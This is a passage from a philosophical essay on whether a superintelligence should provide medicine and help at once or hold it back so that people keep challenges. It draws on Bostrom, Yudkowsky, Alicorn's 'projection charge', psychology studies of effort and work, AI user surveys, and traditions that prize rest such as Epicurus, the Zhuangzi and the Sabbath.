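If the system is instead safe from the start, the optimal delay in the model is zero, because the only benefit of waiting was that the risk fell. If the system held back all its medicine for twenty years so that people could develop it themselves, life expectancy in the model would drop from 1,400 years to about 865, a loss of 38 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent, one of the rates Bostrom uses, reduces the loss to 29 percent.

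These figures overstate the early deaths. At a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year. Even at the actual rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in twenty years. A disease that causes one death in a hundred would kill about 12 million of them.

Bostrom also argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. An old woman might accept a longer wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want a shorter one for hers, and Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. He also describes how a pause could go on forever. If the people who control the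 launch are always fairly young and healthy, each group in charge will have reason to wait a few more decades. The same could happen with a cure that researchers expected to find in twenty years and hadn't found in forty.

Mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent as an argument for racing ahead with AI in present circumstances. He worries that the system will kill people, which is not an objection to a safe machine handing out medicine. A defender of restraint objects instead that Bostrom's models include years of life and their quality but not who brings the improvements about. People's own role in those improvements would have to add a great deal of value to make up for the twenty-year delay. Without discounting, the delay would break even only if every later year were about 1.6 times as good as it would have been with fast help.

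Someone could also deny that the extra years are worth much. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, and agrees that it would favor longer delays. He rejects it because people mostly tire of old age when it brings pain, loneliness and decline, which a superintelligence might remove. But his argument hardly applies to help that neither lengthens lives nor prevents suffering, such as writing people's novels for them. A superintelligence could cure everyone and still withhold that kind of help without shortening anyone's life.

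### Relief first and challenge afterward

People could have relief now and still have challenges later. A superintelligence could cure the sick this year and address everyone's need for difficulty next year. If people missed having problems, it could help them find new ones, but it could not bring back those who had died waiting for a cure. This is a strong reason to put relief first, even for someone unsure which matters more.

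Games are the obvious source of new problems. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines two inhabitants of his utopia who grow restless. One wants to build houses and the other to make scientific discoveries, although machines can supply the houses and the answers at once. Suits says both can go ahead, and both will be playing games, because they are refusing an easier way to get the same result.

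He also gives the best statement of what might go wrong. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like these decide that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. In time, everyone comes to believe that the work is necessary for survival.

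These people are deceiving themselves, and with full knowledge they would stop believing that the work is necessary, though they might still be disappointed. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores how many other activities could lose their purpose. Even studying for pleasure would have no practical point if a machine could put knowledge directly into people's heads. People who want to be the first to prove a great theorem, or to save someone who would otherwise have died, may be unable to do so in a world whose practical problems are already solved.

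A superintelligence that holds back also has trouble giving people a meaningful way to be useful. If it leaves a disease uncured so that people can be useful, it has arranged their usefulness for them, much as a lifeguard might stay in his chair so that a swimmer can save a drowning man. The danger and the rescue are both real, but most swimmers who found out why the lifeguard hadn't moved would be appalled, and would not feel that he had given them something meaningful to do.

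Even if a superintelligence left people no challenges, some purposes would remain, because it matters who carries them out. A daughter may want her father to speak at her wedding, even if a machine could give a better speech. Bostrom thinks that traditions, promises and other people's wishes could give people plenty to do for one another. None of this is as important as curing cancer, and some people would miss having work that important, but nobody would have cancer.

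### The man with toothache

In *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (Tribune, 1943), George Orwell doubts that anyone can describe a utopia attractively. He observes that Dickens's poor Cratchit family enjoy their Christmas dinner because it comes only once a year, while the inhabitants of utopias are usually dreary. He argues that people picture happiness as relief from whatever they suffer, so overworked people imagined a heaven of endless rest. Orwell compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

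This remark counts against the view that relief is all people want. The man is right that he should see the dentist, though he is wrong about happiness and will want something else a month later. Orwell wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculosis would be unthinkable, not one that preserved poverty so that people could keep enjoying their goose. He called ending the miseries of war "a good objective" although he could not say what peace would be like. People want a world without cruelty "as a first step", he wrote, and what they would want after that is less certain.

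Magnus Vinding goes further in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), arguing that reducing suffering deserves special priority and that no amount of happiness for others can make up for the most extreme suffering. If people came to agree with him on reflection, they would not let anyone remain in agony so that others could have interesting work. They could reach the same conclusion from the far weaker claim that agony is worse than a lack of interesting work.

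Vinding's priority on reducing suffering could be dangerous if it were a superintelligence's only goal. Yudkowsky mentions Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from every harm and distress and take away their liberty in the process. Vinding's view need not lead to that outcome, since captivity and despair are forms of suffering too. If people without challenges became as wretched as Mill was at twenty, reducing suffering would be a reason to give them challenges, though not ones like tuberculosis.

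### How far first aid goes

Yudkowsky's guess that people would agree on emergency first aid also supports fast help. He imagines a machine that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree to some proposal, and thinks this might be enough to act on. Relief from severe pain is a good candidate for such a proposal, because nearly everyone understands what it is for, and it is hard to imagine many people firmly wanting strangers to stay in pain after long reflection.

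He also suggested that the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future. Ending a disease prevents one bad thing and leaves people free to live in many ways. Designing a life for everyone, whether perfectly comfortable or with just the right number of obstacles, would take much more agreement. Within days, though, he had the same doubts about this rule as about his background rules.

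The other half of his guess, that people would not want a machine to do humanity's work, supports restraint. Any failure to agree would also lead to restraint, because the machine would then do nothing and the problem would remain. A broken leg is plainly a case for first aid, and writing a symphony is plainly humanity's work. A tedious job that a woman hates but relies on to give shape to her week could be either. Urgency and the harm from delay do little to settle her case, and only she would bear that harm, so the machine would have to find out what she would want.

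## The charge that a few thinkers' taste is projected onto everyone

Someone who loves hard work may guess that this woman would miss her job, and someone who hates routine may guess that she would never think of it again, each judging by their own tastes. According to the *projection charge*, advocates of restraint make this mistake about all of humankind. They enjoy challenge, so they assume that everyone would want it on reflection.

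These thinkers could still be right. A man who loves music and assumes that nearly everyone else does too is correct, even though he never checked. But if the charge is fair, their confidence should count for little until somebody finds out how many people share their taste.

### Butter and scrambled eggs

Alicorn (2012) makes the charge most fully in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*. She goes through more than a dozen of the laws and explains what she finds wrong with them. She does not offer a better list. She thinks she could write one that suited herself, but she doubts that anyone could write one good enough for everybody to live under forever. People it did not suit would have to choose between letting someone alter their minds and living in a world that always felt wrong to them.

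Yudkowsky proposes a law that people should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be, so that each comes as a pleasant surprise. Alicorn answers this law with only a scream. She explains in the comments that she would be pleased to find blueberries at a farmers' market, though she would rather have expected them. She can enjoy a novel without knowing the ending because she is free to look it up. When a friend would not tell her what happened later in a television show, she left the room and read about it on Wikipedia. She seems to be bothered mainly by surprises that somebody else is keeping from her.

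Alicorn objects to difficulty on similar grounds. Yudkowsky admires our ancestors for whittling their own flutes, but she wants to play the flute now and might not get around to whittling until "century seventeen". She plans to make her own butter one day but is glad she doesn't have to every time she wants scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of trouble but made her struggle instead, she would resent it, as she resented busywork at school. She adds that Yudkowsky's contrast between making things yourself and pressing buttons leaves out what people do for one another. Our ancestors also ate food that others had gathered and listened to music that others played.

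Alicorn objects only to forcing people to live by their own strength. When her friend SarahC said she rather liked the idea of living that way, because helplessness is so demoralizing, Alicorn replied that she did not want to stop anyone from doing so.

Alicorn's point about resentment is a good answer to Yudkowsky's comparison of a superintelligence's rules to gravity. Nobody resents gravity for crashing an airplane, because nobody decided that it should. If a superintelligence could make an exception and its designers chose not to let it, the victims would have someone to blame. Alicorn argues that unless the designers lie about this, people will know that whatever they are denied is "somebody's fault". She could accept a frightening utopia, but she thinks a disappointing one would be terribly sad.

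People can also blame someone for help, though. If a machine publishes every proof, mathematicians who hoped to find one themselves will know whom to blame. Alicorn could reply that anyone who wants difficulty can turn down help, while someone who needs help cannot simply supply it. That is true of butter, but nobody can be the first to prove a theorem once a machine has published the proof. Yudkowsky also thinks an easy way around a challenge can spoil it even for those who never use it. When one person's shortcut ruins another person's challenge, somebody will be disappointed whatever the machine does, and its designers will have to explain why they chose that person.

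Alicorn had complained that she did not want to eat bugs for fifty years on a fake savannah while she worked out how to fire pottery. One commenter suspects that she is partly reacting to the thought of losing what she already has, and asks whether it would be so bad to go on cooking as she does now while far better restaurants were possible. A superintelligence that held back in this way would let her keep her present tools and only leave her to invent the next ones. That sounds much more bearable, at least for someone who is already healthy and well fed.

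### Most people are unusual in some way

Another commenter told Alicorn that her dislike of surprises made her an anomaly. A third, AdeleneDawner, answered that people who are anomalous in some way are not particularly rare, and that each of the laws might make somebody scream. The commenter who had called Alicorn an anomaly agreed this was a good point.

Suppose that a utopia has 20 rules and that each rule suits 95 percent of people. If whether a person dislikes one rule is unrelated to whether they dislike the others, all 20 rules would suit only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of people. Nearly two thirds would dislike at least one rule, even though each rule is popular. In reality, dislikes probably cluster, since someone who hates surprises may also hate secrets, so the share of people who like every rule would be higher. It could reach 95 percent only if the same 5 percent disliked every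 rule.

Commenters on Alicorn's post reacted differently to imagined utopias. One was bothered by the treatment of the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but thought the drugged and entertained lives of the upper castes sounded "Awesome!" Another expected to find the prospect of living in any real utopia disquieting, even though he thought he would be happier there. A third, according to someone who knew him, feared that he would hate a utopia produced by humankind's CEV while everyone else enjoyed it. These people all chose to argue about utopias on the same website, so the rest of humankind presumably varies a good deal more.

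The commenter TheOtherDave thinks that leaving people in ignorance we could cure, so that they appreciate knowledge more when they get it, makes about as much sense as leaving them ill so that they appreciate health. Another commenter objects that Yudkowsky was only saying that people would not be satisfied without any challenge. TheOtherDave agrees, but replies that challenge can be good in general without every kind of challenge being good. He argues that nobody would keep death around for the challenge of defeating it, so advocates of withholding knowledge have to defend that particular challenge.

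The comparison with disease seems fair when somebody wants the answer and has no interest in looking for it, like a patient who wants to know why her hands shake. It is less fair to people who enjoy finding things out, as crossword solvers do. An AI could tell people what they ask to know and let the others keep looking, which is nearly all Alicorn asks for.

### A fair method and a confident prediction

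Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Alicorn's post, replies that the laws were not rules for an AI to enforce. He reads Yudkowsky's essays as training in noticing what is wrong with other people's utopias. He thinks they also suggest that writing such rules by hand is a bad idea, since any simple set will provoke complaints like Alicorn's. In his view, a designer should instead give the AI a way to work out what the rules should be.

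Nesov is right about the list, which Yudkowsky addressed to would-be authors and futurists and ended with advice on learning to write fiction. But in *Free to Optimize* Yudkowsky also makes claims about real people, such as that they want to run their own lives. The projection charge applies to those claims whether or not anyone turns them into rules.

A second defense is that CEV would give everyone's wishes equal weight. It would extrapolate Alicorn's wishes as well as Yudkowsky's, and if she still hated surprises after learning more and thinking longer, the machine would take this into account. Someone who builds an AI to follow CEV is therefore not forcing a love of challenge on anybody.

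This defends the method, but not anyone's prediction of what it would produce. Even in a fair election, a candidate who has seen no polls can't be sure of winning, and the more evenly the votes count, the less he can learn from his own vote. Someone who says that CEV would choose restraint because everyone's wishes go into it has given a reason to trust the result, whatever it turns out to be, but no reason to expect restraint.

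Psychologists have found that people do give their own choices too much weight when guessing what others would choose. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House (1977) asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sandwich board with a slogan. Students who agreed guessed that 62 percent of others would agree too, while those who refused guessed only 33 percent. Both groups were guessing about the same campus, so at least one was badly wrong.

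Still, it is reasonable to learn something from one's own case, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out. Suppose you have no idea how many people would, on reflection, want a superintelligence to leave them challenges, so that every share from zero to 100 percent seems equally likely. If you then look at *n* people and find that *k* of them would want this, your best estimate of the share is

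(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If you have looked only at yourself and you would want to be left challenges, the estimated share of people who would want the same is 2/3. This is more than half but less than the roughly 80 percent agreement that Yudkowsky thought might be enough for a machine to act on. If you then meet Alicorn, who would not want it, the estimate drops to 2/4. Her scream is also only one observation, and critics who assumed that everyone wanted as much help as she does would be projecting too.

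The formula also assumes a random sample. People who write essays about the far future in their spare time are not one, since they are likely to enjoy difficult thinking more than most. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people from different walks of life would be.

### William James goes to Chautauqua

People suspected comfortable thinkers of romanticizing struggle long before anyone worried about AI. In *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* (1899), William James describes being appalled by settlers' clearings in the mountains of North Carolina. The settlers had killed the trees and planted corn among the charred stumps. James asked his driver what sort of people had to make such clearings. The driver said that everyone there did, and that they were not happy unless they were bringing another valley under cultivation. James realized that the settlers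 saw the stumps as a personal victory. He thinks everyone is blind in this way to the feelings of people unlike themselves.

The settlers' example helps the defenders of restraint, because the settlers were not comfortable theorists and the professor had failed to see how much the struggle meant to them. But they were clearing the land because they needed corn. We can't tell from the story how they would have felt if someone with plenty of corn had left them to struggle for the sake of their characters.

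In *What Makes a Life Significant?*, James describes visiting Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State with lectures, concerts and sports, and without poverty or crime. He came for a day and was so charmed that he stayed for a week, but he was astonished to feel relieved when he left. He complains of the "atrocious harmlessness of all things" (reprinted in The Sun Magazine) and longs for something savage. Soon afterward, from a train window, he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building. He decided that the heroism he had missed at Chautauqua was all around him in the lives of laborers.

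James then has second thoughts. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, a Princeton graduate who had worked as an unskilled laborer, on men who sold their strength by the hour, took no pride in the work and longed only for quitting time and their wages. James adds that the usual laborer puts up with backaches and long hours for tobacco, beer, a meal and a bed, then starts again the next day and shirks as much as he can. He concludes that hard work makes a life significant only if it serves some ideal the worker holds.

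James's relief at leaving Chautauqua after a week shows how one Harvard professor, who could go home whenever he liked, felt about the place. He does not report asking the other guests whether they felt the same, and many of them may have come because they were tired. James also says that the first thing to learn in dealing with others is not to interfere with their own ways of being happy, provided they do us no violence. That rule should protect people who like ice-cream soda by a lake as much as people who like clearing forests.

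The philosopher John Lachs, in *Human Blindness*, counts ten kinds of blindness where James saw one, and thinks people can improve their moral vision only gradually. If Lachs is right, a thinker who wants to know whether others share his love of struggle will learn little by trying harder to imagine their lives, and more by looking at what they say and do.

### Whether people like thinking hard

People differ in how much they enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call the *need for cognition* and measure with a questionnaire. One item is "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." When John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed the questionnaire in 1982, they checked it on university faculty and assembly-line workers, whom they expected to differ, and the faculty scored higher. This fits the projection charge. If academics enjoy hard thinking more than factory workers do,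 an academic who consults his own feelings will overestimate how much other people want it.

Perhaps even the academics don't enjoy mental effort. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 healthy people did a total of 358 tasks, ranging from sorting sounds to flying simulated fighter missions and operating on patients. After each task, participants rated how hard they had had to work and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 extra points of bad feeling (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

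The researchers expected the link between effort and bad feeling to be weaker for some tasks and some people. They tested 15 possible differences, including education, work experience, feedback and how much freedom people had in carrying out the task. Only the continent made a detectable difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia, but it was still present there.

For the projection charge, the study's main weakness is that it compares group averages. Groups that found their task harder also felt worse on average, but the study could easily miss a minority who greatly enjoyed theirs. David and colleagues warn against applying the result to individuals. Researchers had also assigned most of the tasks, and only 22 of the 358 had consequences for other people or the real world. Defenders of restraint care most about work that people choose and that matters, and the study contains very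 little of it.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, similarly object that self-chosen thinking is missing from the evidence. They expect such thinking to feel better as people put more into it. They also argue that asking people how hard they had to work measures the difficulty of the task, not how intensely they thought. A chess player absorbed in a winning attack may be thinking intensely and finding it easy. Another study, *Mental effort and discomfort*, tracked people's ratings of effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task.

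David and colleagues suggest that the millions of people who play chess do so in spite of the unpleasant mental effort, because they enjoy winning and feeling competent. Erik Bijleveld says the same about Sudoku in Radboud University's *Thinking hard ‘hurts’*. He adds that AI may spare people this effort but also take away some of the meaning, because results feel less rewarding when people have not worked for them.

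A person may dislike effort and still want what only effort can give them. Critics of restraint therefore cannot rely only on the fact that hard thinking feels bad, since many marathon runners would say the same of the last ten kilometers. But Bijleveld's explanation also implies that a love of challenge is less universal than it looks, because the reward has to make up for the effort, and people who usually lose at chess get less of that reward than people who often win.

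### A need for competence

Defenders of restraint can appeal to *self-determination theory*, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. It holds that everyone has basic psychological needs for autonomy, relatedness and competence. People satisfy the need for competence when they feel effective at what they do. According to the theory, satisfying these needs is good for people whether or not they want to satisfy them. If the theory is right, it partly answers the projection charge, because a thinker who noticed his own need to feel capable would have noticed a need that everyone shares.

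Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt more competent had greater well-being, and the link was no weaker among those who expressed less desire to have their needs met. Because the study was a survey, it cannot show whether feeling competent makes people happy or being happy makes them feel competent. The participants were about 20 on average, an age when people have particular reason to worry about what they are good at.

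If the result holds more widely, Alicorn might benefit from being good at things even if she doesn't want to whittle flutes. She agrees, and says that she is good at some things and likes to use tools to do them. Competence doesn't require great difficulty, let alone a problem that an AI has deliberately left unsolved. Someone can feel competent while cooking a familiar dinner for friends. SarahC thinks the worst thing in many people's lives is knowing that they are not good at much. A hard world would make some of them feel worse, and a patient tutor would help them more than an unsolved problem would.

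### Staying busy and going to work

People also seem to want something to do, which is different from wanting it to be hard. In *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang (2010) gave 98 students a 15-minute wait between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and sit idle, or walk to a distant spot and back, and they got a chocolate either way. When both places offered the same kind of chocolate, 32 percent walked, compared with 59 percent when the kinds differed. The students who walked reported feeling happier than those who sat, and Hsee and his colleagues found that busy people were happier even when they had no choice about being busy.

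This is awkward for both sides. Without an excuse to walk, most students chose to rest, as critics of restraint might expect, but they would probably have enjoyed the walk more. If they had known that, more of them might have wanted to go, so better information could favor activity. Still, walking to collect a chocolate is hardly a challenge, and nobody had to withhold anything to get the students to walk. Fifteen minutes of behavior is also weak evidence about what people would want when they may have centuries to fill.

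In *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job* (1955), Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably. Eighty percent said they would, most often to keep occupied. In 2004, Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao surveyed 117 actual lottery winners and found that about 85 percent had kept working in some form.

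These answers don't show that people want challenge, because a job also provides colleagues, a routine and something to say when a stranger asks what they do. Morse and Weiss surveyed only men with jobs, and many winners in the later study had not won enough to retire permanently. But the answers do count against the idea that only intellectuals would miss having work. They count equally against the idea that everyone would, since one in five of the men in 1955 expected to stop working.

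In an experiment, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. All were between 21 and 40 at the start. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labor market by 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. More of the freed time went to leisure than to any other activity.

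The average reduction comes to about a quarter of an hour per working day, but individual reactions may have varied widely. If the 2 percent who left the labor market would otherwise have worked 40 hours a week, they account for 0.8 hours of the average weekly reduction, which is more than half. Most of the others may have hardly changed their hours. Nearly everyone still had a strong reason to keep a job, because $1,000 a month is too little for most people to live on and the payments were due to end. The experiment shows that people use some of their extra money to rest more, but not how much they would rest if it cost them no income.

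### What AI users ask for

None of these studies asks people what they want from a powerful machine. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* comes closer. During one week in December 2025, the company invited users of Claude to take part in an interview that Claude itself conducted, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted the answers by what each person wanted most:

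| Main wish | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Doing better work, with AI handling the routine parts | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and well-being | 13.7% |
| Help with organizing life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

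No single taste predominates here. The largest group, less than a fifth of the total, wants roughly what Yudkowsky recommends, which is to clear away drudgery and make room for harder and more interesting work. About as many people want free time or financial independence. An entrepreneur in Honduras dreams of relaxing while the AI builds their wealth. Someone in Germany would like AI to wash the windows and empty the dishwasher, leaving time for painting and poetry, and complains that at present it is the other way around.

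The interviewer also asked what could go wrong. About 22 percent of people worried about losing autonomy, 16 percent about losing the ability to think for themselves, and 12 percent about losing meaning or creative work. These groups overlap because people could name several worries, but the fear of having too little left to do is not limited to a few essayists. Each of these worries was still a minority concern, and more people worried that AI would be unreliable.

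Anthropic points out that the participants were active users who had already found AI valuable. The sample therefore leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, and those who refuse to use it, perhaps because they would rather do things themselves. It also leaves out people who may need relief the most, such as those without internet access and those too ill or exhausted to sit through an interview. About 23,000 participants, or 29 percent, were in North America, which has about 5 percent of the world's population. About 2,000, or 2.5 percent, were in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent.

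Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was chosen by 48 percent, and making life easier in general by 23 percent. But 56 percent were at least somewhat worried that people would become unable to think without AI, and nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought it did best. Many of them may simply be afraid of losing their income, since job loss was the most common worry. The sample came from a YouGov panel that covers only people in the United States who are online and aged 16 or over.

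These answers suggest that a great many people want AI to cure disease and also want to keep their ability to think and their jobs. They do not suggest that most people want a machine to withhold help so that life stays difficult, and neither survey included a question about that. The projection charge is therefore largely right about what people want now. People who love difficulty for its own sake seem to be one group among many, although far more people want to be active and capable.

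People's wishes on full reflection might differ from their present ones, in either direction. David and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy hard thinking may be better at it and so get more of its rewards. If so, someone who hates puzzles now might come to like them after becoming as capable as they wish to be. But David and colleagues also discuss experiments in which rats that had to run an alley five times for a reward later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to run it once. If people have likewise learned to value effort because it brings rewards, some might value it less once a machine supplies the rewards without the effort.

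The interviews contain a small example of reflection. Many people first said that they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what this would do for them, some realized that they mainly wanted more time with their families. A worker in Colombia was pleased to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. One follow-up question was enough to move these answers from work to something closer to relief. But asking people what their productivity is for nudges them to name something other than work.

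All of these people were also speaking in a world where somebody still has to do the important jobs. One healthcare worker in the United States, who gets more than 100 messages a day from doctors and nurses, told the interviewer that AI had lifted the pressure of documentation, leaving more patience for the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. If a machine took over the explaining too, that might be a further relief, or it might take away the part of the job that paperwork had left too little time for.

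## Cultures that value rest over striving

The debate over whether a superintelligence should hold back its help has mostly taken place in English, among people who tend to enjoy arguing. But in many times and places, people who thought hard about how to live have concluded that the best part of life is rest or calm. Because they reached this conclusion through long reflection, it is better evidence of extrapolated volition than a quick answer to an interviewer. It doesn't simply favor fast help, though, since some of these people would turn down help that Yudkowsky would gladly accept.

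### Five ways to prize rest

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that the goal of life is pleasure, which his *Letter to Menoeceus* describes as a healthy body and a mind free from disturbance (*ataraxia*). He thought that once the pain of want is gone, pleasure can vary but cannot grow, so bread and water give a hungry person as much pleasure as a banquet. One of the *31 Laws of Fun* is that each person's life should keep getting better over time. Epicurus would have seen no need for this law, because he thought a person without pain or fear already has the best possible life.

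The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese collection by various authors from about the fourth to the second century BC, praises *wu wei*, or effortless action. Its best-known example is a cook who carves an ox so smoothly that he has not sharpened his knife in nineteen years. He is still working, but without strain, because he lets the blade follow the gaps between the joints instead of hacking at the ox.

The Jewish Sabbath is a weekly day without work. In Deuteronomy, the commandment covers servants, foreigners and even donkeys, on the grounds that the Israelites were once slaves in Egypt. In *The Sabbath* (1951), the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel argues that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath, and rejects the idea that people rest in order to work better afterward.

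In *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948), the German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper similarly argues that a break that restores people for work is still part of work, whereas leisure is a receptive state in which people take in the world without trying to use it. He also rejects the belief that effort is what makes an action good, citing Thomas Aquinas, who held that virtue depends more on an action's goodness than on its difficulty. Pieper thinks that the highest forms of love and insight come easily. His view conflicts with Bradford's view that achievements are valuable partly because people have to try hard.

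The most recent example comes from China, where in 2021 a former factory worker named Luo Huazhong wrote a post called "Lying flat is justice" about getting by on very little money and work. Many young Chinese took up the phrase, often in protest at the "996" schedule of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Later that year, President Xi Jinping warned against lying flat.

Yudkowsky depicts someone in the Christian heaven as a peasant who tires of never having to work. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun*, an agnostic who had spent two years at a Bible college, points out that the Bible doesn't describe heaven this way. The only long description comes at the end of Revelation, where God wipes away every tear and there is no more death or pain. The commenter recalls nothing about never working again, but a good deal about rest for "those who are weary and heavy laden". Another commenter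 replies that "Christian heaven" usually means what Christians today imagine, and that many people imagine endless hymns.

The correction matters because the Bible promises relief, while Yudkowsky objects to idleness. A peasant might well tire of having nothing to do, but it is hard to believe that after two months he would want his children to start dying again. The same chapters of Revelation say that God's servants will serve him, and when Jesus offers the weary rest, he also offers them an easy yoke.

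### The gardener and the water lift

People who love rest may not want a machine that does everything for them. One of the most famous stories in the *Zhuangzi* is about a man who doesn't want one. In James Legge's translation (Chinese Text Project, *Heaven and Earth*), Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his vegetables. The old man climbs down into a well, fills a jar, carries it back in his arms and pours it out. Zigong tells him about a wooden lever that could water a hundred plots in a day with very little effort.

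The gardener already knows about the lever and says he would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that ingenious devices lead to crafty dealings, and crafty dealings to a "scheming mind". A person with such a mind loses their simplicity and becomes unsettled in spirit, and the Dao, the natural way of things, cannot stay with them. The Chinese for "scheming mind" is *ji xin*, which a thesis on the story, *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi*, translates more literally as "machine heart".

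The gardener therefore wants restraint, at least for himself, but for almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's reason. He carries water because he thinks convenience would make him lose his calm, not because the work is difficult or because he wants to have achieved something. Someone's taste for rest or striving is evidently a poor guide to how much help they want, since the calm-loving gardener refuses a lever, while Yudkowsky would take a cure for cancer from a machine at once despite his love of challenge.

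Retellings often leave out the second half of the story, in which Zigong is so shaken that he walks thirty *li*, more than ten kilometers, before he recovers. When he tells Confucius about the gardener, Confucius is unimpressed. He says the man knows the first thing and not what follows from it, and looks after what is inside him but not what is outside. Confucius suggests that a truly simple person could keep his simplicity while living among ordinary people, which presumably means he could also use a lever.

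Other passages in the same chapter are more favorable to accepting help. In one, a sage describes life under virtuous rulers, where people have more than enough food and wealth and do not know where any of it comes from. This sounds like a superintelligence that provides for everyone and keeps out of sight. In another, the legendary ruler Yao says he does not want riches, long life or many sons, because they bring trouble. A border guard asks what trouble riches could bring if Yao shared them. In the first chapter of the collection, which is included in *The Complete Works Of Chuang Tzu*, Yao tries to hand his empire to a hermit, saying it wastes water to keep irrigating fields while the seasonal rains are falling. If a superintelligence is like rain, the gardener can stop watering by hand.

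Several of these traditions also demand much discipline. The cook in the *Zhuangzi* took three years to stop seeing a whole ox in front of him. Epicurus told Menoeceus to practice his teachings day and night. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 AD, lists 39 kinds of work that people must avoid on the Sabbath, including sowing, baking and writing. A machine could do the sowing and baking, but it could not keep the Sabbath for anyone. It also could not give people Epicurus's freedom from fear unless it altered their minds directly, and a student of Epicurus might reasonably feel that the resulting peace of mind was not his own.

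These traditions come much closer to favoring fast help, however, when bodies are in danger. Epicurus counted freedom from bodily pain as half of happiness, and would have had no reason to refuse a cure. The Mishnah allows people to break the Sabbath whenever a life may be at risk, but it puts Sabbath rest ahead of quick relief from minor pain. Someone with a toothache may not rinse his teeth with vinegar on the Sabbath, though he may dip his food in vinegar as usual, even if that cures him.

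### Calm, excitement and the ranking of values

Old books record the thoughts of a few people, mostly men with time to write. Psychologists have tried to find out how widely people in different countries share such ideals. *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would like to have. In two studies that controlled for how people actually felt, European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese did, while Hong Kong Chinese and Asian Americans valued calm more than European Americans did.

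This fits the claim that advocates of exciting futures have a taste particular to their culture. But people can feel calm while they work hard, as gardeners and cooks do. A preference for calm is a reason to avoid a utopia full of adventures and nasty surprises, but it does little to settle whether people or a superintelligence should cure diseases.

A broader comparison comes from Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*. They used a survey in which people rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The main results come from 13 countries, with samples that ranged from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 in Finland. After an adjustment for the fact that people in some countries give higher ratings to everything, the averages were:

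| Value | What it includes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Being helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, curiosity, choosing one's own goals | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice, a world at peace | 4.42 |
| Security | Family security, social order | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition, influence | 3.85 |
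| Hedonism | Pleasure, enjoying life | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Daring, a varied and exciting life | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Humility, accepting one's portion in life | 2.85 |
| Power | Wealth, authority | 2.35 |

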